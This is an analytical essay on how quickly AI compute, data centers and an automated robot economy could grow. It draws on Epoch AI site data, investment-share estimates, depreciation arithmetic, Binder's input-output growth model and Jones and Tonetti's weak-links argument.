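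The record for computing capacity at a single site has also risen quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, which means growing 3.3-fold a year. When Epoch AI varied the uncertain dates and sizes in simulations, it got annual growth of between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 held the record at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly on the trend line. So the past growth in site sizes does not support the forecast either.

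In June, Epoch AI expected no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected the size of the largest data centers to return to trend as Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open more capacity. Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would still be about 30% below the trend line but within its range of uncertainty.

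The gap is wider for power. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace continued from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts in November 2026, the record would exceed 4,000 megawatts by mid-2028. But Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), is due to reach only 2,263 megawatts. A company could still expand a site or link several sites, but it would have trouble starting a 4,000-megawatt project now and finishing it in eighteen months.

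The wider data center industry may also be slowing. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) reports that capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 6 a year later. Developers announced 25 gigawatts of new US projects in the last quarter of 2025, about half the previous quarter's total. But the main markets exclude many of the remote places where companies now build for AI, so this evidence is weaker than the list of individual sites.

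The forecast has therefore been wrong about spending so far, but it may be right about construction from 2027 on. It was mainly about clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody has finished one yet.

### How growth can be faster than construction

A constant lead time delays growth without slowing it, provided that many projects overlap. Suppose every data center takes two years to build, and companies start 1 gigawatt of them in 2024, 2.5 gigawatts in 2025 and 6.25 in 2026. They will finish 1 gigawatt in 2026, 2.5 in 2027 and 6.25 in 2028, so the amount they finish also grows 2.5-fold each year. Britain's railway companies grew the same way in the 1840s, with projects that took about four years.

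In a modern example, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centers that different developers are building for Anthropic at the same time, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing. No single developer had to find all the land, permits and power connections, which are scarcer than money.

Growth does slow if the lead time itself gets longer. At 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years. If it also adds a year to the wait, it takes 3.5 years, and growth falls to about 1.9 times a year. Capacity would still double in about 13 months. (Delays do more harm when builders need the output of one factory to build the next, as they would with self-multiplying factories.)

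Long lead times do prevent companies from responding quickly to news. If a breakthrough in January 2027 made companies want ten times as many data centers, few of the extra ones could open before 2029, and chips from newly planned fabs would arrive in 2031 or later. Until then, hardware growth would depend mostly on what companies had already ordered. If software suddenly improved, it would have to run on the chips already installed or on order.

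Computing capacity also grows faster than construction because each new chip does more. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. Those rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grew about 1.4 times a year. OpenAI's data center power grew 9.5 times between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing capacity grew about 17 times. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

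Better chips also increase how much compute each dollar buys. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends multiply the compute the companies can buy by 2.2 each year, close to the observed 2.5.

### How much of the economy the buildout takes

Estimates of AI's share of investment vary mainly because they count different things. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts AI-related construction, computers and networking equipment inside the United States, and gets about 0.8% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, points out that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the same quarter, or about 2% of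 US GDP. But that total includes their foreign sites and assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) tracks the same five companies over time. Their spending rose from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025, and company forecasts imply 2.4% for 2026. By comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The paper estimates that the five companies will spend 3.4% of GDP, or $1.09 trillion, in 2027. Spending would grow by 44% that year after nearly doubling in 2026, which is another sign that growth may be about to slow.

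The research firm TS Lombard expects the AI buildout to overtake the Gilded Age railway boom as the largest infrastructure project in US history (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). But AI investment is still a far smaller share of the economy than British railway investment was in 1847. The table compares AI, railways and steam. The asset lives and wear rates for steam and railways are rough assumptions, as is the investment share for steam.

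| | Steam engines | Railways | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 11–17 years (1800–1907) | About 3 years (1830–1850) | About 9 months (since 2024) |
| Lead time | Months, or 1–2 years with a new mill | About 4 years | About 2 years for a data center, 4–5 for a new fab |
| Asset life | About 30 years | 30 years or more | About 4 years for chips, 15 for buildings and power |
| Yearly wear | 3% | 3% or less | 25% for chips, 7% for buildings and power |
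| Time to close half the gap at constant spending | 23 years | 23 years or more | Under 3 years for chips, about 10 for buildings and power |
| Yearly investment, share of GDP | Probably under 0.5% | 5% in 1844, 13% in 1847 | 0.8% in the US; 2.4% counting five companies' worldwide spending |

AI hardware has a lead time between those of steam and railways, but it has grown much faster than either. In these three cases, lead time is a poor guide to how fast capital grows.

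### Why short-lived capital adjusts quickly

The second-to-last row of the table comes from the capital equation, ΔK = I − δK. With constant yearly investment I and wear rate δ, it gives:

final stock = I / δ

time to close half the remaining gap = 0.69 / δ

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which also appears in the doubling-time rule. At a wear rate of 3%, closing half the gap takes 23 years. At 25%, the rate Wachter and Wachter use for AI capital, it takes about 2.8 years.

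A country building railways could therefore raise its spending once and see its network grow for decades, while a company that does the same with AI chips gets most of the effect within about five years. This is one reason AI growth could be less gradual than hardware lead times suggest.

Short-lived capital is not an advantage in itself, however. With the same spending, an industry that uses it approaches its final capital stock faster because that stock is smaller, and it always has less capital than an industry whose capital lasts longer. Suppose two industries start with no capital and each invests $100 billion a year. If 25% of the first industry's capital wears out each year, its stock levels off at $400 billion. If 3% of the second's wears out each year, its stock eventually levels off at $3.3 trillion. After ten years, the first has $367 billion of capital, 92% of its final level,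 and the second has $864 billion, 26% of its final level.

Maintaining a $4 trillion stock of AI hardware takes $1 trillion of replacements a year if 25% of it wears out annually. Most of this spending is still to come, because so many of the chips are new. Epoch AI says that chip retirements probably have little effect on the total so far, and that the exact lifespan of a chip is disputed. If chips last six years instead of four, the wear rate is about 17%, and half the gap takes four years to close.

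Replacing old chips brings in better ones. If spending stayed flat and chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, total computing capacity would eventually double about every 2.6 years. The building, cooling and power connection can last 15 years, so an owner can replace the chips several times without repeating the slowest parts of the project. Each upgrade could take only months, as long as the new servers fit the old building's power and cooling.

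Wachter and Wachter infer from the investment figures that companies are acting as if AI productivity had jumped by a factor of 2.7. In their model, such a jump raises the AI sector's output by 93% before anyone installs new equipment, and by another 39% once capital has caught up. For the later years they assume, without deriving the rate from data, that companies close a third of the remaining gap each year. They point out that the boom doesn't fit standard models of investment, which predict a burst of spending that then fades, whereas actual spending has accelerated.

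### Limits that money does not quickly remove

AI companies already pay a lot for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $543 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million. Paying twice the normal price for power is therefore worthwhile if it lets a company open a year earlier, which is why so many use expensive on-site turbines. But a higher bid for a transformer mostly moves the buyer up the queue. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and need more factories and skilled workers to increase supply, and past booms and slumps may make them cautious about expanding.

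Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. That would leave about a quarter of the announced power in use. Forecasts that add up announcements will therefore be far too high, but the lists of individual sites used above include only projects where construction has started.

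Local opposition has become another obstacle in the United States. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where one of OpenAI's Stargate sites is located, has banned future data centers, and that residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan.

A town can't stop the whole buildout by blocking a project, because developers can go elsewhere. More likely, the developers lose months and end up on sites with worse power connections. State or national restrictions would limit the buildout much more.

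Money has been easier to raise than Epoch AI expected in 2025. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and lenders have since put up nearly the whole amount. Larger companies guaranteed much of the debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. These investors paid for construction long before they could see what the finished data centers would earn, whereas the lead-time forecast assumed investors would be far more cautious.

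Financing could still become a limit at a larger scale. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five largest spenders' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, making them more dependent on lenders. Worldwide AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year. Three doublings from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, perhaps 6% of world output. Investment in British railways briefly reached twice that share of a much smaller economy, then fell by half. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

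China has ample energy but is short of AI chips. Its leading AI chipmaker, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China, including the chips it makes itself, and 72% has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and new fabs there must do without ASML's most advanced machines. A Chinese company with money, land and electricity can therefore build a data center in a year or two and still lack the chips to fill it.

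## How fast automated factories and robots could multiply

People currently build the chip factories, data centers and power plants that AI needs. If robots could do that work and also build more robots, the stock of machines could grow in proportion to its size without more human workers. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. Most estimates of how long the stock of machines would eventually take to double range from a few months to about two years. But there would be very few robots at the start, and the economy as a whole would probably take several years to double for the first time.

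### Why robots would come later than software

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to come years after the model copies that could control them, because manufacturers have to make every robot out of motors, gears and metal. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If yearly production doubled every year, they would make their millionth humanoid at the end of 2030. If production kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, they would make it in 2028.

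Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by ten within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, so factories can build more factories and robots on their own. With current physical technology, the stock of robots would at first double in about a year.
3. Very small machines assemble products atom by atom and copy themselves in days or weeks.

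Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* uses the same stages and calls the last one atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of that kind, so the estimate for it is speculative. The estimate of about a year for the second stage is easier to check because it depends on factories that already exist.

National totals provide one way to check this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving counts about $34 trillion of equipment, structures and public infrastructure behind US production in 2017. The country produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services that year. If labor were free and all of this output became new capital, the stock would grow by about 57% a year. Subtracting perhaps 7% for wear leaves 50%, so the stock would double in 1.4 years. The 50% corresponds to Trammell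 and Korinek's sA − d with s, the share of output that goes into new machines, set to 1.

That calculation is crude because some of the economy's output, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, can't be used to build factories. Binder instead went through the economy industry by industry and worked out how fast the industries that make capital goods could expand each other.

### Binder's maximum growth rate

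Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

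Other official data give the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

or x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year, and g is the growth rate. Tables A, D and B give the inputs, replacements and capital that each industry needs per dollar of output. Economists call the g that solves this equation the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing with a given set of production methods.

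In an imaginary economy with one industry, $70 million of machines make $100 million of output a year. Of that output, $50 million is used up as parts and materials, and $7 million replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $43 million becomes new machines, so the stock of machines grows by 61% a year.

Binder's result for the real US economy of 2017, with 398 industries and free labor, happens to be the same, 0.61 a year. His rates are continuous, so at 0.61 output multiplies by about 1.8 in a year. When an economy growing this fast has to build its own robots and computers, machinery makes up 17% of its output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

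Factories can also run for more hours. Binder's "emergency" case has every plant working around the clock, as in a war, with stops for maintenance. He thinks a robot economy would land somewhere between that and a theoretical maximum with no stops at all. He then makes a series of deductions:

| Growth rate per year | Plants run as in 2017 | Emergency | Doubling time, emergency | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
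| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 |
| After paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 |
| After doubling the cost of mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 |
| After construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 |
| After consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 |

These are rates for physical output, not GDP. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP because an industrial explosion would change prices too much for the conversion to be meaningful. Doubling machines, steel and electricity also wouldn't double what people consume unless the economy used some of that capacity to produce consumer goods and services.

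#### Robots and computing

Binder expects replacing workers with robots to lower the growth rate only slightly, because he expects the robots to be cheap. He assumes a mass-produced humanoid costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labor worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. He assumes the computing needed to match a human brain is 10^15 calculations a second, the same estimate that gave the lowest count of OpenAI's digital workers. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, would then replace more than a hundred people. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate would be 0.46, a doubling every year and a half.

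Chips are the part of this deduction most open to doubt. In replies to readers, Binder (djbinder) accepts that growth could slow sharply if AI needs a thousand times more compute, though he expects falling inference costs to remove this constraint before long. He doubts that chips would be a bottleneck because chip factories would be a small share of all capital, so the economy could make up for their long lead times by building more of them.

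*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is less optimistic. It estimates that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any work people do) would raise manufacturing growth rates by only 20% to 30%, so output of the most advanced chips would grow by 17% or 18% a year instead of 14%. This is a self-described guess, based on more than three years of deploying AI in chip factories. It also concerns how fast today's industry could speed up, whereas Binder asks how fast an economy could grow after reorganizing for growth. Both could be right, in which case chips would delay the transition for longer than he expects.

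#### Metals and fuel

Miners usually take the best deposits first, so faster growth means poorer ore. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. But mining is a small part of the economy, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely use up the world's reserves. Coal could last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. In an all-electric economy, Binder's emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, both at projected 2030 costs. The 0.70 in the table is meant to allow for cleaner power as well as poorer ores, but these estimates are well below it. Someone who expects the world to stop burning fossil fuels should therefore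 start from about 0.45 or 0.50 before deducting anything for delays or consumption.

#### Consumption

The last row of the table assumes that owners reinvest a little over half of output, in line with the preferences economists usually assume. This assumption reduces growth more than any other in the table, and it is the least certain. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If people in a robot economy consumed the same share of its net output, growth would fall from 0.59 to about 0.12 a year and a doubling would take almost six years, which is too slow to count as abrupt.

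Binder argues that competition would raise reinvestment. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. This seems a good reason to expect high investment during an arms race, but a weaker one if a single country or company is far ahead.

The results aren't peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with coarser data for 18 countries, and the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding two countries with doubtful statistics.

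### What construction delays do to growth

A constant lead time delays data centers without slowing their growth, as long as the money and materials come from elsewhere. It does slow the growth of factories that build factories, because a factory can't help build the next one until it is finished.

Suppose each unit of working capital produces r units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts work after a lag of T years. The stock K then grows according to how much capital was at work T years earlier:

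dK/dt = r × K(t − T)

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) at that time, so

g = r × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more expensive. With r = 0.79 and a lag of one year, the solution is about 0.49. This table compares an economy that could grow at 0.79 a year without delays with one that could grow at 0.03:

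| Lag | Growth if r = 0.79 | Doubling time | Growth if r = 0.03 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 2.8% | 24 years |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 2.7% | 26 years |

This illustration has only one kind of capital, but its results are close to those of Binder's model, which covers several hundred industries. If all capital has a lag of half a year, his model gives 0.58 and the formula gives 0.59. If structures have a lag of two years and equipment half a year, his model gives 0.46. Structures are about half of all capital, so the average lag is then about 1.25 years, for which the formula gives 0.45.

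The lag is shorter than the full construction time because builders use up materials gradually, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through the project. A factory that takes a year to build has a lag of about six months, and the bottom row of the table corresponds to projects that take eight years. Even if everything in the economy took as long to build as a leading-edge chip factory, the economy would still double in about two years.

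The two right-hand columns show that construction time can't explain the gradual growth of the industrial era. A four-year lag reduces growth only from 3% a year to 2.7%. Delay alone would have to be about 109 years to hold an economy with r = 0.79 down to 3% growth.

Binder attributes the low r to a shortage of labor. Extra factories are of little use without workers, so societies consume most of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. His historical data support this. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the von Neumann rate with free labor has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with machinery that is expensive to build. American capital in 1947 could therefore have doubled in well under a year if workers had been free and unlimited. The tables don't go back to the age of steam, but early British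 factories also needed many workers.

Construction time had little effect on industrial growth, but it would greatly slow a robot economy. A four-year construction lag makes doubling take about 11% longer when r is 0.03 and nearly three times as long when r is 0.79. At high growth rates, shortening the lag helps more than making machines more productive. With a four-year lag, doubling r from 0.79 to 1.58 cuts the doubling time from 2.6 to 1.9 years, while shortening the lag to one year instead cuts it to 1.4 years.

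Binder assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment in his main estimate. Applying the same lags to the all-electric solar economy lowers its growth rate from 0.45 to about 0.40. If its owners then reinvested a little over half of output, it would double in a little over three years, which is much slower than his headline figure but still abrupt.

His lags leave out the time buyers spend waiting in line. He treats the multi-year backlogs for transformers and turbines as queues that would disappear once there were enough factories. That is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth, but today's economy has not.

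### Starting from today's economy

An economy with few robots and too many shops and offices can't grow at the maximum rate straight away. Binder therefore built a second model, with 71 industries, that starts from today's economy just after full automation becomes possible. In the model, a planner decides each year which industries to expand, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its current level.

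In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because they are so small today. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital, so Binder uses them as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy. According to Binder's summary, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

The first doubling takes 4.3 years if the economy invests up to half its output and construction has a lag of six months. The second then takes 2.3 years, because by that point the economy consists largely of industries that help each other grow. A first doubling in four to five years is at the edge of what counts as abrupt. If the economy invests 30% and the lag is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% hardly speeds it up, because the industries that make capital goods can't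 use the money any faster.

A small start delays the explosion only modestly. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a self-multiplying robot sector. If they invest 13%, about the share the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. Although the second investment is 130 times smaller, the robot sector needs only about seven extra doublings to make up the difference.

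#### Reusing old buildings and machines

In Binder's model, letting the planner tear down existing capital and reuse the parts brings the first doubling at most a few months sooner, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the value. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, but most of this capital is used to make things that people need, and much of what the robot economy could do without is housing, which is of little use for building factories. AI chips are easier to convert, because owners can switch them to a new model in minutes.

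Converting existing factories can save more time in a single industry. Denain and Rivière report that Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric cars, whereas a new plant in the West usually takes more than two years to build. Plants like this one could help produce the first robots, but there are too few of them to speed up the whole economy by much.

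Demand for human workers might rise in the early years. Binder expects investors to bid for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first and more people might work in factories.

### The first robot factories

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast a robot industry could grow in these early years, before robots do much of the building. They assume that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work, but that ordinary engineers and workers still run production.

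| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth of humanoids is less impressive than it looks, since most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms are an established product with a steady market, yet their growth has been slow, which shows that useful machines don't necessarily multiply quickly.

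Production can speed up a lot when demand jumps. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the most comparable wartime cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière infer that established types of robots could double every 10 to 16 months after a similar jump in demand. Wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which would be harder in peacetime. But robots that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any of the wartime products did.

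The first delay is building new factories, which might take six to nine months per robot plant in China with unlimited money. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, a small workforce for such an important product.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes enough suitable reducers each year for about 500,000 humanoid robots. Reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could multiply production by 10 to 30 within a few years. Hands with many small motors would need more reducers, though simple grippers may be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing.

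If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 million to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. To reach the plausible range, production would have to double every six to eight months from their assumed starting point of 200,000 a year.

That is faster than Binder's whole economy could double, even though people would still be doing the work. A small industry can grow this quickly because it draws steel, motors and machine tools from a much larger economy, as Britain's early railways drew on the rest of British industry. Once robots made up a large share of all capital, they would have to produce those inputs themselves, and their growth would fall toward the von Neumann rate.

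The two sets of estimates are roughly compatible. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Five to ten million new humanoids a year would put the world on a similar path, if AI could control them well enough by then.

### Doubts about the assumptions

Binder's results depend on full automation of physical production. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, since people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, including surgery and handling radioactive material. He also responds to the possibility that a few tasks will resist automation, but an economy that still needed many human workers would not grow at these rates. He says that people who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that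 they may be right.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables show what industries need in order to grow, but not whether AI will become capable enough or whether owners will choose to invest. The calculation is more useful as evidence against the claim that physical production can't double in a year or two.

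The estimates are probably too low because they assume 2017 production methods. Factories without people don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Owners would also gain by building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine does almost all of its useful work, relative to the size of the economy, in its first few years. After adjusting for changes like these and allowing some older methods, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months before accounting for consumption. He is fairly confident about the savings from removing people but less confident about the other adjustments, some of which he extrapolates well beyond the data.

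New technology could make growth faster still, but few people have studied this in detail. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* identifies only one public attempt to work out what an economy with abundant AI workers could build, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. Its panels would last one year instead of 25, and he estimates that the system, including the factories that make it, could double every ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and industries with longer supply chains, such as robots and chips, could limit the economy to slower growth.

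Governments could also slow or forbid construction. Some of Binder's later estimates assume that permits take no time, but real projects can spend years on permits and grid connections. He expects regulation to delay growth but not stop it everywhere, because a state or country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer and better armed than one that didn't. Local bans would therefore probably have little effect. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips could matter more, since a robot economy would need those chips from the start and a newcomer would take years to build its own supply.

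## Why more copies may not raise output at once

A company with plenty of chips can still get little extra output from more copies of a model. Copies that plan chemistry experiments need a laboratory, and copies that design car parts need a factory to make them. Economists call such inputs complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the other. Permission to do the work can also be a complement. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, includes several bottlenecks but leaves out others, such as rules that could keep AI from doing the work of lawyers and judges.

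### The part of a job that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a chemist spends ten hours on an experiment: eight on planning and analysis, and two waiting for an instrument that runs at a fixed speed. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times as fast, the experiment takes 2.8 hours. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, it takes just under 2.1. Even unlimited copies can't get it below two hours, so the job becomes at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967:

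speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

Here f is the share of the time that stays fixed (20% in the example) and n is how many times faster the rest becomes.

A chemist who runs one experiment at a time leaves the laboratory's instrument idle for eight hours out of ten. Copies running experiments side by side could keep it busy and complete five times as many, but going further would require a second instrument. Extra copies can therefore raise output quickly while existing equipment has spare capacity, but after that somebody has to build more.

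### The weak-links argument

Some economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call a task a "weak link" when a shortage of it limits the value of all the others. This idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

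Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would rise if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. If it is 0.3, the researchers' preferred value, the gain would be less than 1%.

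They also consider cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do on a computer and assume to be a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 19% when σ is 0.3. (The paper gives 18% because of a rounding error.) The gain is very sensitive to σ. It rises to 50% when σ is 0.5, and output more than triples when σ is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti's reading of history supports the idea that the range of automated tasks matters more than how well machines do any one of them. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in private-sector total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if existing kinds of machines had improved as fast as they did. Extra copies of a model that can do only the tasks it already does would be limited in the same way. The 87% is a rough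 estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when businesses automated each task, a measurement they call "heroic", and the figure falls to 57% when σ is 0.1.

They then simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across the private sector, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

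Under the paper's formula, if 5% of tasks always needed people, infinitely productive automation of the rest would raise output 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the simulations.

### Whether freed workers can do the remaining tasks

Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation but thinks they matter much less, because workers whose jobs AI takes over can move to the tasks that still need people. If one task in twenty still needs people, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. He expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

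Binder's twentyfold figure uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law with 5% of the work fixed. It is much larger than the 3.6 from Jones and Tonetti's formula because that formula holds the amount of every other task constant, so people whose work is automated add nothing elsewhere. Binder's figure is even conservative on this point, since it fits an economy that needs tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), where automation would add nothing unless workers moved to other tasks.

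The example of cognitive work shows how much this matters. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and capital each account for a third of GDP, and AI takes over all the cognitive work. The first row of the table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula. The other rows use the same kind of production function, but with all the cognitive workers moving to manual jobs, doubling the manual workforce.

| Output compared with before | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
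|---|---|---|---|
| Freed workers do nothing else | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| They move to manual jobs, with the same capital | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4.7 times |
| They move, and capital doubles as well | 2.4 times | 3 times | 6.8 times |

When σ is 0.3, about two-thirds of the total gain comes only after the capital stock has doubled, because twice as many builders and machinists need more tools and workshops. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at the peak of its economic boom, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer who builds AI systems. Even at that rate, doubling takes about five and a half years.

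Binder's reply also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs and will take them. A translator can't rewire a house without training. If output doubled every year, it would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, and by then nineteen out of twenty workers would have had to change tasks. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell by about four-fifths over the thirty years from 1820 to 1850. Workers might move faster if the new jobs paid very well and AI helped train them, but probably not fast enough to make that shift in a little over four years.

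Binder's second reply doesn't depend on anyone changing jobs. Many of the tasks that people may want other people to keep doing, such as babysitting and singing, are not inputs to factories. These tasks would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, and might take up a growing share of spending, but they wouldn't stop anyone from making more steel or robots. Output of physical goods could then grow abruptly while GDP grew more slowly. The reply doesn't apply to tasks that factories may also need, such as rewiring a building.

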